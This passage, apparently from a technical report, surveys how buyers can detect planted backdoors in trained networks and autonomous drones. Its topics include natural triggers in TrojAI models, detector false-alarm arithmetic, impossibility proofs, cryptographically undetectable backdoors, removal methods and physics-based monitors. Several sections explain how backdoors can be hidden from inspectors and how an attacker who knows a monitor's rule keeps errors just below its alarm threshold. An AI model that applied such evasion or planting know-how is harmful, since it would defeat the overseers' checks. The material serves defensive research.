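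One natural trigger, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture, made an image classifier assign 94% of 50,000 test pictures to a single wrong class. Another, the word "tomatoes", could reverse the verdict on 90% of the test reviews in a model that judges whether film reviews are positive. Tao and colleagues traced the problem mainly to the composition of the training data. The total of 315 depends on how hard they searched and how large a change they allowed, so it does not measure how often such triggers occur. It matters more to an inspector that every model had at least one, because a scanner sensitive enough to find them all would raise an alarm on every clean model in the sample.

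#### How natural triggers misled TrojAI's detectors

*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that up to 40% of the 552 clean training models in the second round of the TrojAI competition had natural triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones. The models classified invented traffic signs, some of them very similar. In one model, two classes were blue octagons that differed only in a small central symbol. A scanner found a small patch that made the model classify the first sign as the second, and reported a backdoor. The patch resembled the second sign's symbol, so the network was responding to the feature that distinguished the two signs.

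The planted patches in that round covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so a scanner that avoided the problem by looking only for very small patches would have missed the larger ones. But when Liu and colleagues set the size limit at 3,200 pixels, the scanner ABS flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

TrojAI's evaluators looked for clean models that at least half of the teams had misjudged. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine of the first twelve rounds, and 1% to 3% in the other three. In the fifth round, which tested language models that classify product reviews as positive or negative, at least half of the teams misjudged 36 of 252 clean models. Half of the 36 had been trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, although the round used 11 collections.

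In several rounds, the misjudged models had also received stronger adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it. This is surprising, because TrojAI introduced adversarial training in its third round to suppress natural triggers, and Liu and colleagues saw a lower false-positive rate in that round. The training may prevent some false alarms and cause others. The evaluators found only correlations and did not confirm that the misjudged models had natural triggers.

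Much less is known about large language models. The evaluators began a study of natural trojans in them but measured only models that they or others had poisoned on purpose, and did not count natural triggers. In one poisoned model, the trigger word "thick" received more of the model's attention than it did in a clean copy. The comparison used only five prompts and required knowing the trigger, so it offers little help to an inspector who has just found a suspicious word.

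### Signs that a trigger was planted

One possible sign of a planted flaw is how reliably its trigger works. For TrojAI's eleventh round, again on traffic signs, the evaluators used optimisation to design the most effective patches they could for both clean and trojaned models. The patches matched the planted triggers in size and position. Some patches on trojaned models worked more than 80% of the time, but many of these turned out to reproduce the planted trigger. Excluding those, clean and trojaned models were about equally vulnerable, and no comparable patch worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers worked nearly every time.

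Reese and colleagues concluded that natural weaknesses had not distorted the programme's scores, but they also report that such weaknesses often led to false alarms. The 80% limit is not a general rule, since Tao and colleagues' natural patch worked 94% of the time on an ordinary network. An attacker can also choose a less reliable backdoor. A trigger that nearly always works is therefore some evidence of planting, but one that works 60% of the time could be planted or accidental.

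EX-RAY checks whether a suspected trigger is made of features that already distinguish two classes. It finds the smallest set of internal features that, when swapped between pictures of the two classes, also swaps the network's answers. It then does the same for pictures with and without the trigger. If the two sets largely overlap, EX-RAY treats the trigger as natural. For the blue octagons, both sets would describe the central symbol.

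Liu and colleagues added this test to ABS and ran it on the second-round models with patch triggers. False alarms fell from 218 to 19 among the 552 clean models (39% to 3%). But detections of trojaned models also fell, from 254 to 198 of 276, so EX-RAY misclassified 56 planted triggers as natural.

EX-RAY compares features, which are only indirect evidence of intent. An attacker could build a trigger from features that already distinguish two classes, and EX-RAY would probably classify it as natural. It could also mistake an accidental association in the gauge reader for a planted one if the inspector's own pictures contain no yellow stickers, because yellow would not appear among the features that separate safe gauges from dangerous ones.

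### How many alarms are real

False alarms matter most when compromised models are rare. Microsoft's scanner for language models, described in the previous section, detected 87.8% of trojaned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Suppose a buyer uses it on 10,000 models, of which one in 100 is compromised. It flags about 88 of the 100 compromised models. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 99 of the 9,900 clean ones, and the share of alarms that are real is

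(0.01 × 0.878) / (0.01 × 0.878 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.47

So even with a false-positive rate of 1%, slightly more than half of the alarms would be false, and the test on 13 clean models is too small to establish a rate that low. The 95% upper bound on the rate is about 21%. At that rate, the scanner would flag more than 2,000 clean models along with the 88 compromised ones, and only about 4% of its alarms would be real.

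#### Adding a second test

The effect of a second test is easiest to calculate with odds. Before any test, the odds that a model is compromised are 1 to 99. An alarm multiplies them by the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. With a detection rate of 87.8% and a false-positive rate of 1%, that factor is 87.8, which gives odds of 87.8 to 99, or a 47% probability. If a second, independent test with the same rates also raises an alarm, the odds rise to about 78 to 1, or 99%. But a buyer who acts only on double alarms catches 77% of compromised models, compared with 87.8% for a single test.

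Here, "independent" means that a false alarm from the first test does not make one from the second more likely. Suppose instead that the second test also flags 80% of the clean models that the first test wrongly flagged, and 87.8% of the compromised models that it correctly flagged. The second alarm then multiplies the odds that a model is compromised by only 0.878/0.8, or about 1.1.

| False-positive rate of each test | Real after one alarm | Real after two, if independent | Real after two, if the second repeats 80% of false alarms |
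|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47% | 99% | 49% |
| 21% | 4% | 16% | 5% |

Two detectors trained on the same data are likely to repeat each other's mistakes. If most of the trojaned examples come from one supplier's training program, both detectors may learn to recognise that program and flag the same clean models. TrojAI's results suggest that detectors do share errors. Several teams misjudged the same models, but this is weak evidence by itself, because four independent detectors that each wrongly flag 10% of clean models would still produce two or more false alarms on about 5% of them. Stronger evidence is that half of the misjudged models came from the grocery reviews, one of 11 collections, which would be unlikely if the errors were unrelated.

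A buyer can make a second test more independent by using a different kind of evidence, such as the training pictures instead of the weights. But even two fully independent tests can both detect a natural trigger, because the trigger does exist. Repeating such tests gives stronger evidence that the flaw exists, but doesn't show whether somebody planted it.

### When the difference matters

Whether a flaw was planted or accidental makes little difference to safety at first. A drone that reports a safe pressure because it sees a yellow sticker endangers the plant either way, and the operator has to stop relying on the reading until someone repairs the network. Tao and colleagues stress that an attacker can exploit a natural backdoor just as well as a planted one.

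Whether a backdoor was planted may affect how easy it is to remove. Liu and colleagues found planted backdoors easier to remove, because natural ones can reflect a real similarity between two classes. Tao and colleagues were more optimistic about natural backdoors, and removed the ones they studied by retraining, which reduced accuracy by less than 2%. Liu and colleagues also argued that users can keep a model with natural backdoors if they use it with discretion. That may be reasonable for a model that sorts bird photographs, but it is a poor policy for one that reads pressure gauges.

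A planted flaw means that someone at the supplier, or with access to the supplier's systems, is hostile. That person may have planted other flaws, in the same product or in others, so the buyer has to repair the one that the inspector found and also re-examine everything that came by the same route.

The attacker can also choose when the flaw causes an error. Suppose one picture in 10,000 happens to contain a yellow sticker, and a fleet of drones takes 1,000 pictures a day. An accidental flaw causes a false reading about once every ten days, probably on different gauges and usually when the pressure is normal. An attacker who knows the trigger can put a sticker on every gauge just before the pressure rises. An outsider could do the same with a natural trigger, but would first have to discover it, while the person who planted a backdoor already knows its trigger.

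If the buyer mistakes an accident for sabotage, an honest supplier may lose its contract and engineers may waste months on a search. The opposite mistake lets the attacker keep their access. The buyer can reduce both risks by immediately isolating the component and preserving the records, and by making no accusation until the investigation is complete.

### Evidence outside the software

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* distinguishes released products that behave suspiciously from those that investigators have confirmed to be malicious. It also points out that an agent could leak data because of a backdoor in its weights, a false entry in its memory, a malicious plug-in or a single hostile message. These causes can leave identical traces in the log of the agent's actions, so investigators have to examine each one separately. Even a confirmed backdoor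 in the weights does not prove that the original developer put it there, because anyone who later retrained, compressed or redistributed the model could have done so.

The change history is usually the best place to start. For written code, it can show which account added the flaw, when, and the reason given. A harmful line in a change described as a spelling correction is more suspicious than the same line in a difficult rewrite. For a trained network, investigators can use the equivalent record, of training data and settings, to repeat the training. If several new copies also treat yellow as safe, the cause is in the recorded data or settings, and the investigators can find out who supplied the pictures with stickers. If none does, the delivered weights probably did not come from the recorded process, which would be strong evidence of tampering if the record is complete.

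Access records can show which account changed a file, from which machine and at what time. They don't establish who was using the account, since an attacker may have stolen the password. An insider who administers the system may also be able to alter the records, so a copy held by someone else is more reliable.

A repeated pattern can reveal that bugs were planted, even if each one could pass for an accident. Missing checks are a common mistake, but it is hard to explain as chance when the same contributor leaves out three and each omission gives the same outsider access. Investigators have to compare these bugs with the contributor's other work, because someone who wrote half of a program will have written many of its bugs. They also have to look for honest causes, such as a faulty example that the contributor copied three times.

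All of this evidence has to exist before anyone finds the flaw. A buyer who receives only a file of weights can't reconstruct the training history, and a supplier under suspicion has a reason to withhold or edit it. The buyer can ask for the training records and change history in the contract, and have an outside party store copies starting with the first delivery.

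## What has been proved about the limits of inspection

Every detector described so far misses some planted functions, perhaps only because nobody has built a good enough one. A proof that detection is impossible also rules out detectors that nobody has thought of yet. Researchers have proved such limits for program code and for some kinds of trained network, and the conditions of each proof matter as much as its conclusion.

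### No checker is right about every program

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs have a given property of behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has that property. For example, no procedure can determine for every drone's planner whether it will ever skip valve 12. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "if", which anyone can check with a text editor.

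Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, reached the same conclusion about viruses, which he defined as programs that can infect others by changing them to include a copy of themselves, possibly a modified one. His earlier text, *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984), gives a short proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a procedure D can take any program and always answer correctly whether it is a virus.
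2. Write a program C that runs D on C itself. If D answers "virus", C does nothing. If D answers "clean", C infects another program.
3. If D answers "virus", C infects nothing, so D is wrong. If D answers "clean", C infects a program, so D is wrong again. Therefore D cannot exist.

The proof also works for other planted functions. If C skips valve 12 instead of infecting a program, it defeats any procedure meant to recognise every planner that skips valves.

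Cohen used a similar argument to show that no procedure can always tell whether two versions of a program are equivalent. In his example, each version runs the procedure on the pair. The two then behave differently if the answer is "equivalent" and alike if it is "different", which makes the answer wrong either way. So no tool can always tell whether a software update changes the drone's behaviour.

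These proofs assume a computer with unlimited memory. A real drone has a finite number of states, so an inspector could in principle check them all. But a single kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states, which is too many to check in practice.

### What the proofs leave open

For each detector, the proof provides one program that the detector misjudges, though a different detector may judge it correctly. Cohen's example is a virus that marks infected files with 1234567 in the first line. A scanner can easily look for that number, but the attacker can easily change it to 123456. David Chess and Steve White later proved the stronger result that there can be a virus that no detector recognises in all its forms without error.

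Inspectors can get around these results in at least three ways. One is to accept only restricted programs, such as a loop-free planner with few enough possible inputs that a checker can try them all and give a definite answer.

A checker can also answer "unknown" when it is not certain whether a program is a virus. Suppose a program C runs the checker on itself and infects another program unless the answer is "virus". The checker can avoid a mistake on C only by answering "unknown", and C then infects a program. A buyer who wants to be safe therefore has to reject every program that gets this answer, including some harmless ones. A checker that always answers "unknown" would never be wrong, so a checker's value depends on how many useful programs it can clear.

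Finally, the supplier can deliver a proof with the code. Finding a proof that a planner visits every valve on its list may be very hard, but checking one is mechanical, because the checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. The buyer doesn't have to trust the supplier, since a false proof fails the check. However, the proof covers only the property somebody wrote down, and engineers have so far produced such proofs mainly for small pieces of software.

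Evans (2017) concludes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that security researchers should redefine the problem and aim for methods that work well in practice. The results of Rice and Cohen give little support to the U.S. Air Force's 2015 claim about autonomy, because they apply equally to ordinary and autonomous software, and Cohen's program C needs only a few lines besides its copy of the detector.

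### What "undetectable" means for a trained network

An ordinary trained network does a fixed number of calculations on each input and then stops, so Rice's theorem does not rule out a perfect checker. The obstacle is the time the checker would need. The proofs that inspecting networks has limits therefore come from cryptography, which relies on problems that a computer could solve in principle but not in a practical amount of time.

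*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compares an honest trainer with a dishonest one. The dishonest trainer produces a model and a secret key, which they can use to flip the model's answer by slightly altering the input. An inspector receives a model from one of the two trainers and has to say which. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient procedure does noticeably better than guessing. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the level of security much as a password's length does.

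The definition has two main versions:

- **Black-box undetectability** applies to an inspector who can only submit inputs and see the outputs, like a customer who uses a model over the internet.
- **White-box undetectability** applies to an inspector who has the complete description of the model, including every weight and connection. It is much harder for an attacker to achieve.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that an attacker can plant a backdoor in any model so that no efficient procedure limited to querying the models can find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but impractical to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on this assumption, though nobody has proved it. Someone who has seen many triggered inputs still can't make a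 new one, because each contains a digital signature that only the holder of the key can produce. The theorem does not guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from someone who reads the weights.

The white-box theorems cover two narrow kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer whose random weights stay fixed while training adjusts only the output layer. In one kind the hidden units compute cosines, and in the other they replace negative numbers with zero (ReLU units). The dishonest trainer runs the agreed program on the agreed data and plants the backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient procedure can detect the backdoor, even with all the weights and the training data.

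A hidden backdoor may still be of little use to its owner. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that in the cosine networks, people without the key can efficiently find stronger misleading inputs than those the key provides.

### A backdoor that unlimited computing barely reveals

Bogdanov and colleagues proved a theorem that does not depend on limits to the inspector's computing power. It covers networks with many layers, under three conditions:

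- The first layer combines n input numbers into m numbers, using random weights from a normal distribution. Here m is much smaller than n, and training never changes this layer.
- The later layers roughly preserve distances. They can't turn a small difference between two inputs into a very large one, or a large difference into a very small one.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

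The theorem measures the difference between honest and backdoored models by total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two random sources give to the same event. For example, the distance between one toss of a fair coin and one toss of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is 0.1, because the probabilities of heads are 0.5 and 0.6. If somebody picks one of these coins at random, tosses it once and reports the result, the best strategy is to guess "biased" after heads and "fair" after tails, which is right 55% of the time. In general, the best possible success rate is (1 + d)/2 for a distance d. A faster computer cannot improve on this rate, because a single toss contains no more information about which coin was picked.

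For every efficient training program that meets the three conditions, there is a dishonest version that also produces a secret key. The total variation distance between the full descriptions of the honest and dishonest models, including their weights, is about √(m/n), ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. With n = 10,000 inputs and a first layer that reduces them to m = 100 numbers, √(m/n) is 0.1. If that were the exact distance, an inspector with unlimited computing power would be right at most 55% of the time.

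Anyone with the key can change any input while keeping the model's output almost the same. Under standard assumptions about the hardness of lattice problems, nobody without the key can efficiently find any pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. The key holder's advantage grows roughly as 2^(n/m), divided by factors for the network's size and the distortion in its later layers. In a small experiment on a single layer with 100 inputs and 10 outputs, an input change made with the key changed the output by 1.6 × 10^-10, while none of three search methods found a change smaller than 0.03.

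An inspector with unlimited time could find such a pair of inputs by trying every pair. But honestly trained networks of this kind also contain such pairs, so finding one would not prove that anyone planted it.

The table lists what each theorem requires.

| Theorem | Models covered | What the inspector has | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, black-box | Any | Queries, limited computing | One-way functions exist |
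| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, cosine units | One hidden layer with fixed random weights | All weights and training data, limited computing | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, ReLU units | One hidden layer with fixed random weights | All weights and training data, limited computing | Finding a sparse pattern hidden in random data is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Many layers, under the three conditions | All weights, unlimited computing | None for hiding the backdoor; hard lattice problems for the holder's advantage |

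### What follows for an inspector

For the models that the white-box theorems cover, no inspection of the finished network can support a general certificate that it has no backdoor. If the total variation distance between the distributions of honest and backdoored models is 0.1, an inspector who certifies 95% of honest models will also certify at least 85% of backdoored ones. The word "fundamentally" in the 2015 claim is justified for these models, but the reason is that the attacker controls the random numbers, not that autonomous systems are complex.

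The distance applies to one model at a time. Bogdanov and colleagues give a simple test that comes close to the limit. It adds up the squares of the first layer's weights, which tend to be slightly too small in a backdoored model. One model provides little evidence, just as one toss provides little evidence that a coin is biased. But if a supplier plants a new backdoor in every model it delivers, the small differences add up, and at a distance of 0.1 the pattern would begin to show after roughly a hundred models.

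Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues wrote that under standard cryptographic assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". This claim is broader than their white-box theorems, which show that certain backdoors in certain networks are undetectable. The theorems do not guarantee that a backdoor planted by poisoning the training data will be undetectable, and the researchers note that existing statistical defences suggest poisoning usually leaves detectable traces. The high scores of some detectors in the TrojAI competition therefore do not conflict with the theorems.

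Few networks in use meet the conditions. The gauge reader turns a large picture into one of three answers, so its later layers must discard information, which breaks the second condition of the 2026 theorem. Developers also normally train the first layer of a network instead of leaving it random. Even in Bogdanov and colleagues' demonstration on pictures of clothing, the first layer reduced 784 numbers to 256. That makes √(m/n) equal to 0.57, which would allow an inspector to be right 79% of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues left the exact distance for real network sizes to future work.

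These limits may extend to a wider range of models. Bogdanov and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Choudhary and colleagues that applies to already-trained image classifiers and holds against inspectors with limited computing power. They also describe a 2024 result that covers some language models, but it is far from practical because even the honest models have to contain deliberately scrambled circuits.

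An attacker also can't hide every kind of harm this way. A backdoored model that is indistinguishable from an honestly trained one has to behave like it on nearly all ordinary inputs, so a planner that skips a valve on every tenth flight would be distinguishable. In the 2026 theorem, the holder of the key can make the network treat a changed picture as the same as the original, but can't choose the network's output. The attacker must still deliver the altered input, which is easy with a text message to a software agent but harder with a drone's camera, where light and angle change the pixels.

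### Checking the training instead of the model

A buyer who can't learn enough from the finished model can check how the supplier made it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues discuss cryptographic methods that let the supplier prove it ran the agreed training program correctly. Checking the proof takes the buyer much less work than repeating the training.

A proof that the training program was run correctly is not enough by itself, because the white-box backdoors are planted by running that program with tampered random numbers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues list three remedies. The buyer can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that they drew them properly, or several servers can generate them jointly, which works as long as at least one server is honest. For example, each server commits to a secret number between 0 and 99, all reveal their numbers, and the last two digits of the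 sum become the result. If at least one server picks its number at random, every result is equally likely, whatever the others chose.

Training records have the same problem. If an auditor repeats the training with the recorded random numbers and gets identical weights, the record is accurate, but the repeated run also reproduces any backdoor that came from those numbers. The buyer therefore has to choose the random numbers before training starts, or have somebody train a new copy with fresh ones. For a network as small as PX4's neural controller, training a new copy is probably simplest.

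Producing a proof of correct training also takes the trainer considerably more work than the training itself. Such proofs suit cases where the supplier only provides computing power for a task the buyer has fully specified. If the supplier chooses the data and designs the network, a proof shows only that they followed their own plan, which may include poisoned data.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

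*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a buyer might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, much as people wash their hands without knowing whether there are germs on them. The idea comes from older work on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds numbers between 0 and 99, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers on 15% of its inputs, scattered at random. To add 37 and 45, the user picks a random number, say 20, and asks the program for 37 + 20 and 45 − 20. The user then asks it to add the results, 57 and 25, and gets 82. At least one of the three calls is wrong at most 45% of the time, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer nearly always gives the right result.

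A similar method provably works for trained models if the true relationship between inputs and answers is close to linear. Suppose an attacker has corrupted a model's answer for the input 5. The user instead asks about random inputs, such as 1 and 2, and gets 20 and 30. A straight line through these points gives 60 at 5. When each input consists of many numbers, the user picks two random points on a line through the input of interest, extrapolates from the model's answers at those points, repeats this several times and takes the median. The method needs no access to the weights and no new training examples.

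The method magnifies errors. In the basic version, the guaranteed limit on the error is the model's usual error multiplied by 20 times the number of input variables. With 15 variables, guaranteeing an answer within 3 units requires a model that is accurate to within 0.01 units on nearly all inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also give a version for polynomials, where errors can grow much faster. Another version produces a whole clean model for certain functions of yes-or-no variables, such as shallow decision trees.

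All versions depend on two conditions. The suspect model has to be accurate on average, which the buyer can test on a modest number of examples. The true relationship between inputs and outputs also has to belong to a known simple family, with inputs spread evenly over a known range. The buyer usually has to assume this second condition holds, but it doesn't depend on the supplier, so an attacker who controls only the model can't violate it.

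No method of this kind can work for every relationship between inputs and answers. If the right answer for one input is unrelated to the answers for others, the model's correct answers elsewhere don't help, and the buyer might as well train a new model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, found a similar limit in a different setting, where the attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. With unlimited computing, defending a class of models is exactly as hard as learning it from examples. With limited computing, defence is easier than learning, but impossible for classes rich enough to contain programs that nobody can understand.

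Two simpler remedies work for more kinds of model but give weaker guarantees. The buyer can run the model on several copies of each input, with random noise added to each copy, and average the answers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that this works against triggers much smaller than the noise. However, an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, and more noise makes the model less accurate. The buyer can also retrain the model a little, but they also proved that an attacker can rewrite any network, at about the same size, so that it gives the same answers but the usual step-by-step training doesn't change it.

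The gauge reader does not meet the conditions for guaranteed removal, because real photographs are a tiny and uneven sample of all possible pictures, and the reading is not a simple function of the pixels. A component that estimates battery use from 15 measurements might be close enough to linear, but if it is, the buyer could train a replacement from a few dozen examples. Removal saves the most work when the relationship is simple but has thousands of inputs, and correct examples are expensive to collect.

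## Contextual awareness: checking behaviour against its surroundings

A buyer who has tested a drone, read its code and scanned its trained networks may still have missed a planted function. When the function acts, it usually changes something that other equipment can observe, such as the drone's path, the valves it photographs or a pressure reading. Contextual awareness uses a monitor to detect such changes by checking the system's behaviour against its surroundings and mission. The monitor works without information about the trigger or access to the code, but it can raise an alarm only once the function is active, which may be in mid-flight.

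The U.S. Air Force did not explain in its 2015 report how contextual awareness would help to find malware, but other recommendations in the report give some idea. They include situation models that supply expectations for interpreting new information, and monitors that look for "contextual violations" of the assumptions behind a design. A steady sideways push on a drone designed for still indoor air would be one such violation.

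### From prediction to alarm

A monitor of this kind uses a model to predict what the sensors should report or what the system should do next. It subtracts each prediction from what it observes to get a residual, then applies a rule to determine when the residuals justify an alarm.

Suppose a drone is 10 metres along a corridor and moving at 2 metres per second. A tenth of a second later it should be at 10.2 metres. If the position sensor reports 10.25 metres, the residual is 0.05 metres. *Attack-Aware Multi-Sensor Integration Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation Systems* (2017) explains that residuals average zero in normal operation, because noise pushes them in both directions, and that an attack shifts the average.

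The simplest rule raises an alarm whenever one residual exceeds a threshold. A single gust of wind can set it off, while a small error can persist for an hour without doing so. The cumulative-sum rule, introduced by the statistician Page, adds the errors up instead:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + |r(t)| − b)

Here r(t) is the residual at step t, and S starts at zero. The allowance b covers ordinary error, so S rises when the residual is larger than b and otherwise falls towards zero. The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold.

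If the allowance b is 0.5 metres and the threshold is 5 metres, a constant residual of 2 metres adds 1.5 metres to S at each step. S is 4.5 metres after three steps and reaches 6 metres at the fourth, when the alarm sounds. A constant residual of 0.4 metres is smaller than b, so S stays at zero and the alarm never sounds.

The harm the smaller error can do depends on where each prediction starts. Suppose false positioning signals shift a drone's reported position by another 0.4 metres at every step. If the monitor starts each prediction from the latest reading, the prediction already includes all the earlier shifts, and the residual stays at 0.4 metres. After 600 steps, or one minute at ten steps a second, the reported position is 240 metres from the true one.

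If the monitor instead predicted the whole flight from the take-off point, the residuals would grow by 0.4 metres at each step, and the alarm would sound at the sixth. But such a prediction would soon be wrong even without an attack, because small errors about wind and motor power add up. *SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020), a study of monitors for drones and cars, points out that a vehicle would not need sensors if engineers could predict its motion exactly.

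They also calculated the worst that an attacker who knows the rule can do without causing an alarm. The attacker keeps S exactly at the threshold, which in the example allows one jump of 5.5 metres followed by 0.5 metres per step, for a total of 305 metres after 600 steps. This figure is more useful to a buyer than a detection rate because it limits the undetected error however clever the attacker is.

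#### False alarms against undetected harm

An engineer can reduce the undetected drift by lowering b. With b = 0.3 metres, the 0.4-metre error raises S by 0.1 metres per step and causes an alarm at the fifty-first step, after a drift of about 20 metres. But if ordinary wind produces residuals averaging 0.35 metres, S also rises during normal flights, and the monitor raises a false alarm about every hundred steps. *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes the same trade-off for the threshold, where a low value causes frequent false alarms and a high one lets attacks go undetected.

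Engineers also have to choose the allowance based on realistic conditions. The AgiPIX drone's path error was 0.06 metres in simulation and 0.14 metres in real flight. If a monitor used that error as its residual, an allowance of 0.1 metres would look generous in the simulator. In real flight, S would rise by an average of 0.04 metres per step and pass a threshold of 5 metres after about 125 steps, even though nothing was wrong.

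A second rule, which checks whether residuals keep the same sign, can catch some of what the first misses. Noise makes residuals positive or negative at random, so a long run of one sign suggests a steady drift. The chance that 20 random residuals all have the same sign is about one in 500,000. *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) tested a rule of this kind on a simulated ground vehicle that drove round a five-metre square. The rule detected two attacks on the speed sensor that the researchers had designed to stay below the cumulative-sum alarm. A steady wind can also produce residuals of one sign, so this rule can raise false alarms.

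### Physical laws and agreement among sensors

The most reliable expectations come from physics. Akowuah and Kong define a physical invariant as a property that a physical system always has because its motion follows physical laws. For example, a drone of known weight that tilts by a known angle has to accelerate sideways. If its sensor readings show that it tilted but stayed in place, either a reading is false or another force is acting on it.

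In *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018) fitted equations of motion to records of normal missions. Five missions were enough for one drone. Their monitor predicts a quantity such as the roll angle, adds up the squared errors over a short window (2.6 seconds on that drone) and then starts again from the measured state. They tested it on 11 real and simulated combinations of vehicle and control software, including drones and ground rovers. The attacks falsified sensor readings, falsified motor signals or altered control settings.

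The monitor detected every attack, after 0.2 seconds on average, and raised no alarms in 20 normal missions per vehicle. By the rule of three, 20 missions are only enough to show that the false-alarm rate for one vehicle is below about 15% per mission.

Quinonez and colleagues compared this method with their own, which uses more exact equations and the cumulative-sum rule. On a real Intel Aero drone, their monitor detected nearly all attacks with a false-positive rate below 2%. The 2018 method had a false-positive rate of about 40% at a similar detection rate. Choi and colleagues probably got perfect scores in 2018 because the attacks they tested were strong. Their monitor missed attacks only when the threshold was very high, which suggests that the attacks were large and easy to separate from normal errors.

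The newer monitor was also fast, raising an alarm 0.2 seconds after false positioning data began to mislead a drone and 0.1 seconds after a false camera image shifted the lane line that a model car was following. In another test, an attacker who knew the rules falsified a drone's altitude reading for 20 seconds. With the 2018 monitor, the drone crashed without an alarm. With the newer one, the attacker could avoid detection only by making small changes, and the drone returned to its altitude afterwards. Better predictions therefore reduce, but don't eliminate, the harm that an undetected attack can do.

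The more sensitive monitor also seems to have been easier to disturb. In simulation, gusts of wind caused false alarms until Quinonez and colleagues added a wind sensor and used its readings in the predictions. Choi and colleagues found only small errors in winds of up to 25 metres per second (storm force). More context can reduce false alarms, but the wind sensor is another device that an attacker could spoof.

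#### Comparing one sensor with another

Several sensors often measure the same thing. If an inspection drone's laser scanner and inertial unit both give a speed of about 2 metres per second while its optical-flow sensor gives 3.4, the optical-flow reading is probably wrong. With only two sensors, the monitor can detect a disagreement but can't tell which sensor to reject.

*Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (2017) describes a systematic way to detect false sensor readings and motor commands. The monitor tests several hypotheses, each of which assumes that certain sensors are trustworthy. For each hypothesis, it estimates the robot's state from those sensors and calculates how far the other readings differ from what that state would produce. It then selects the hypothesis that best fits the data and tests whether the differences are too large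 to be noise. It also estimates errors in the motor commands, so it covers cases where the robot does not carry out the commands its controller sent.

Agreement between sensors is good evidence only if their readings are independent. On the AgiPIX drone, a fault or malicious function in the microcontroller that times the laser scanner could distort the position estimate even if the scanner and the inertial unit both worked correctly. If all the readings pass through one piece of software, that software can make them agree. Quinonez and colleagues say their monitor needs at least one combination of sensor and motor signal that can still expose the attack.

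### Continuity over time

Real objects do not appear from nowhere or turn into something else, but they may seem to in the output of a deceived perception system. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) uses this to detect false laser signals that make a car appear on an empty road. Its monitor predicts where objects should be from their earlier motion and compares this with what the laser scanner detects. It had a detection success rate of 98% and a recall of 91%, and ran 41 times a second. The paper leaves for later work attacks that add the false car to a continuous series of frames. This is a serious gap, because a false car that approaches gradually would not seem to appear from nowhere.

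*That Person Moves Like A Car*, by Man, Muller and colleagues, describes PercepGuard, a monitor that checks whether an object moves like the thing the detector has identified. In a typical attack, someone puts a pattern on the back of a car so that the vehicle behind classifies the car as a person and brakes. PercepGuard uses a second neural network to classify the object from the shape and movement of the tracker's bounding boxes alone. If the two classifications differ, it raises an alarm.

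On recordings of real driving, PercepGuard detected up to 99% of attacks with a false-positive rate of at most 5%. Detection fell to 85.6% when attackers also designed the pattern to distort the boxes. Adding the vehicle's own speed and its speed relative to the object returned detection to 99% in simulated driving. These speeds help because a person does not keep pace with a car on a motorway, even if the object's box is tall and narrow like a person's. In real-world tests with patterns on a screen or from a projector, PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks.

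Even these results may not be good enough for the road. If a car tracks 200 objects an hour, a 5% false-positive rate means ten false alarms an hour. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), which proposes a rival defence, also got a weaker result when it tested PercepGuard on 147 sequences in which cars had been made to look like pedestrians. PercepGuard's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, was 0.781. Detecting 99% of attacks with 5% false positives would give about 0.97 in a test with equal numbers of attacked and clean sequences. The researchers found the attacked sequences hard to produce, so the test may not have been representative.

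Newer monitors learn several kinds of consistency at once. *AD²* (2026) trains a classifier on images from three cameras with overlapping views, taken at two successive moments. A real object near the edge of one camera's view should also appear in the neighbouring view, and in both a moment later. The classifier learns normal agreement from the images, so nobody has to write each rule.

A language model can apply looser kinds of context. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) describes Hudson, a driving agent that receives perception results as text. In one case, the perception software tracked the car in front correctly for three frames, then the attacker changed the car's label to "stop sign". Ordinary driving software would have stopped, but Hudson recognised that the new label contradicted the earlier frames and kept its speed. A few successful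 cases show that such reasoning is possible, but not how often it would raise a false alarm.

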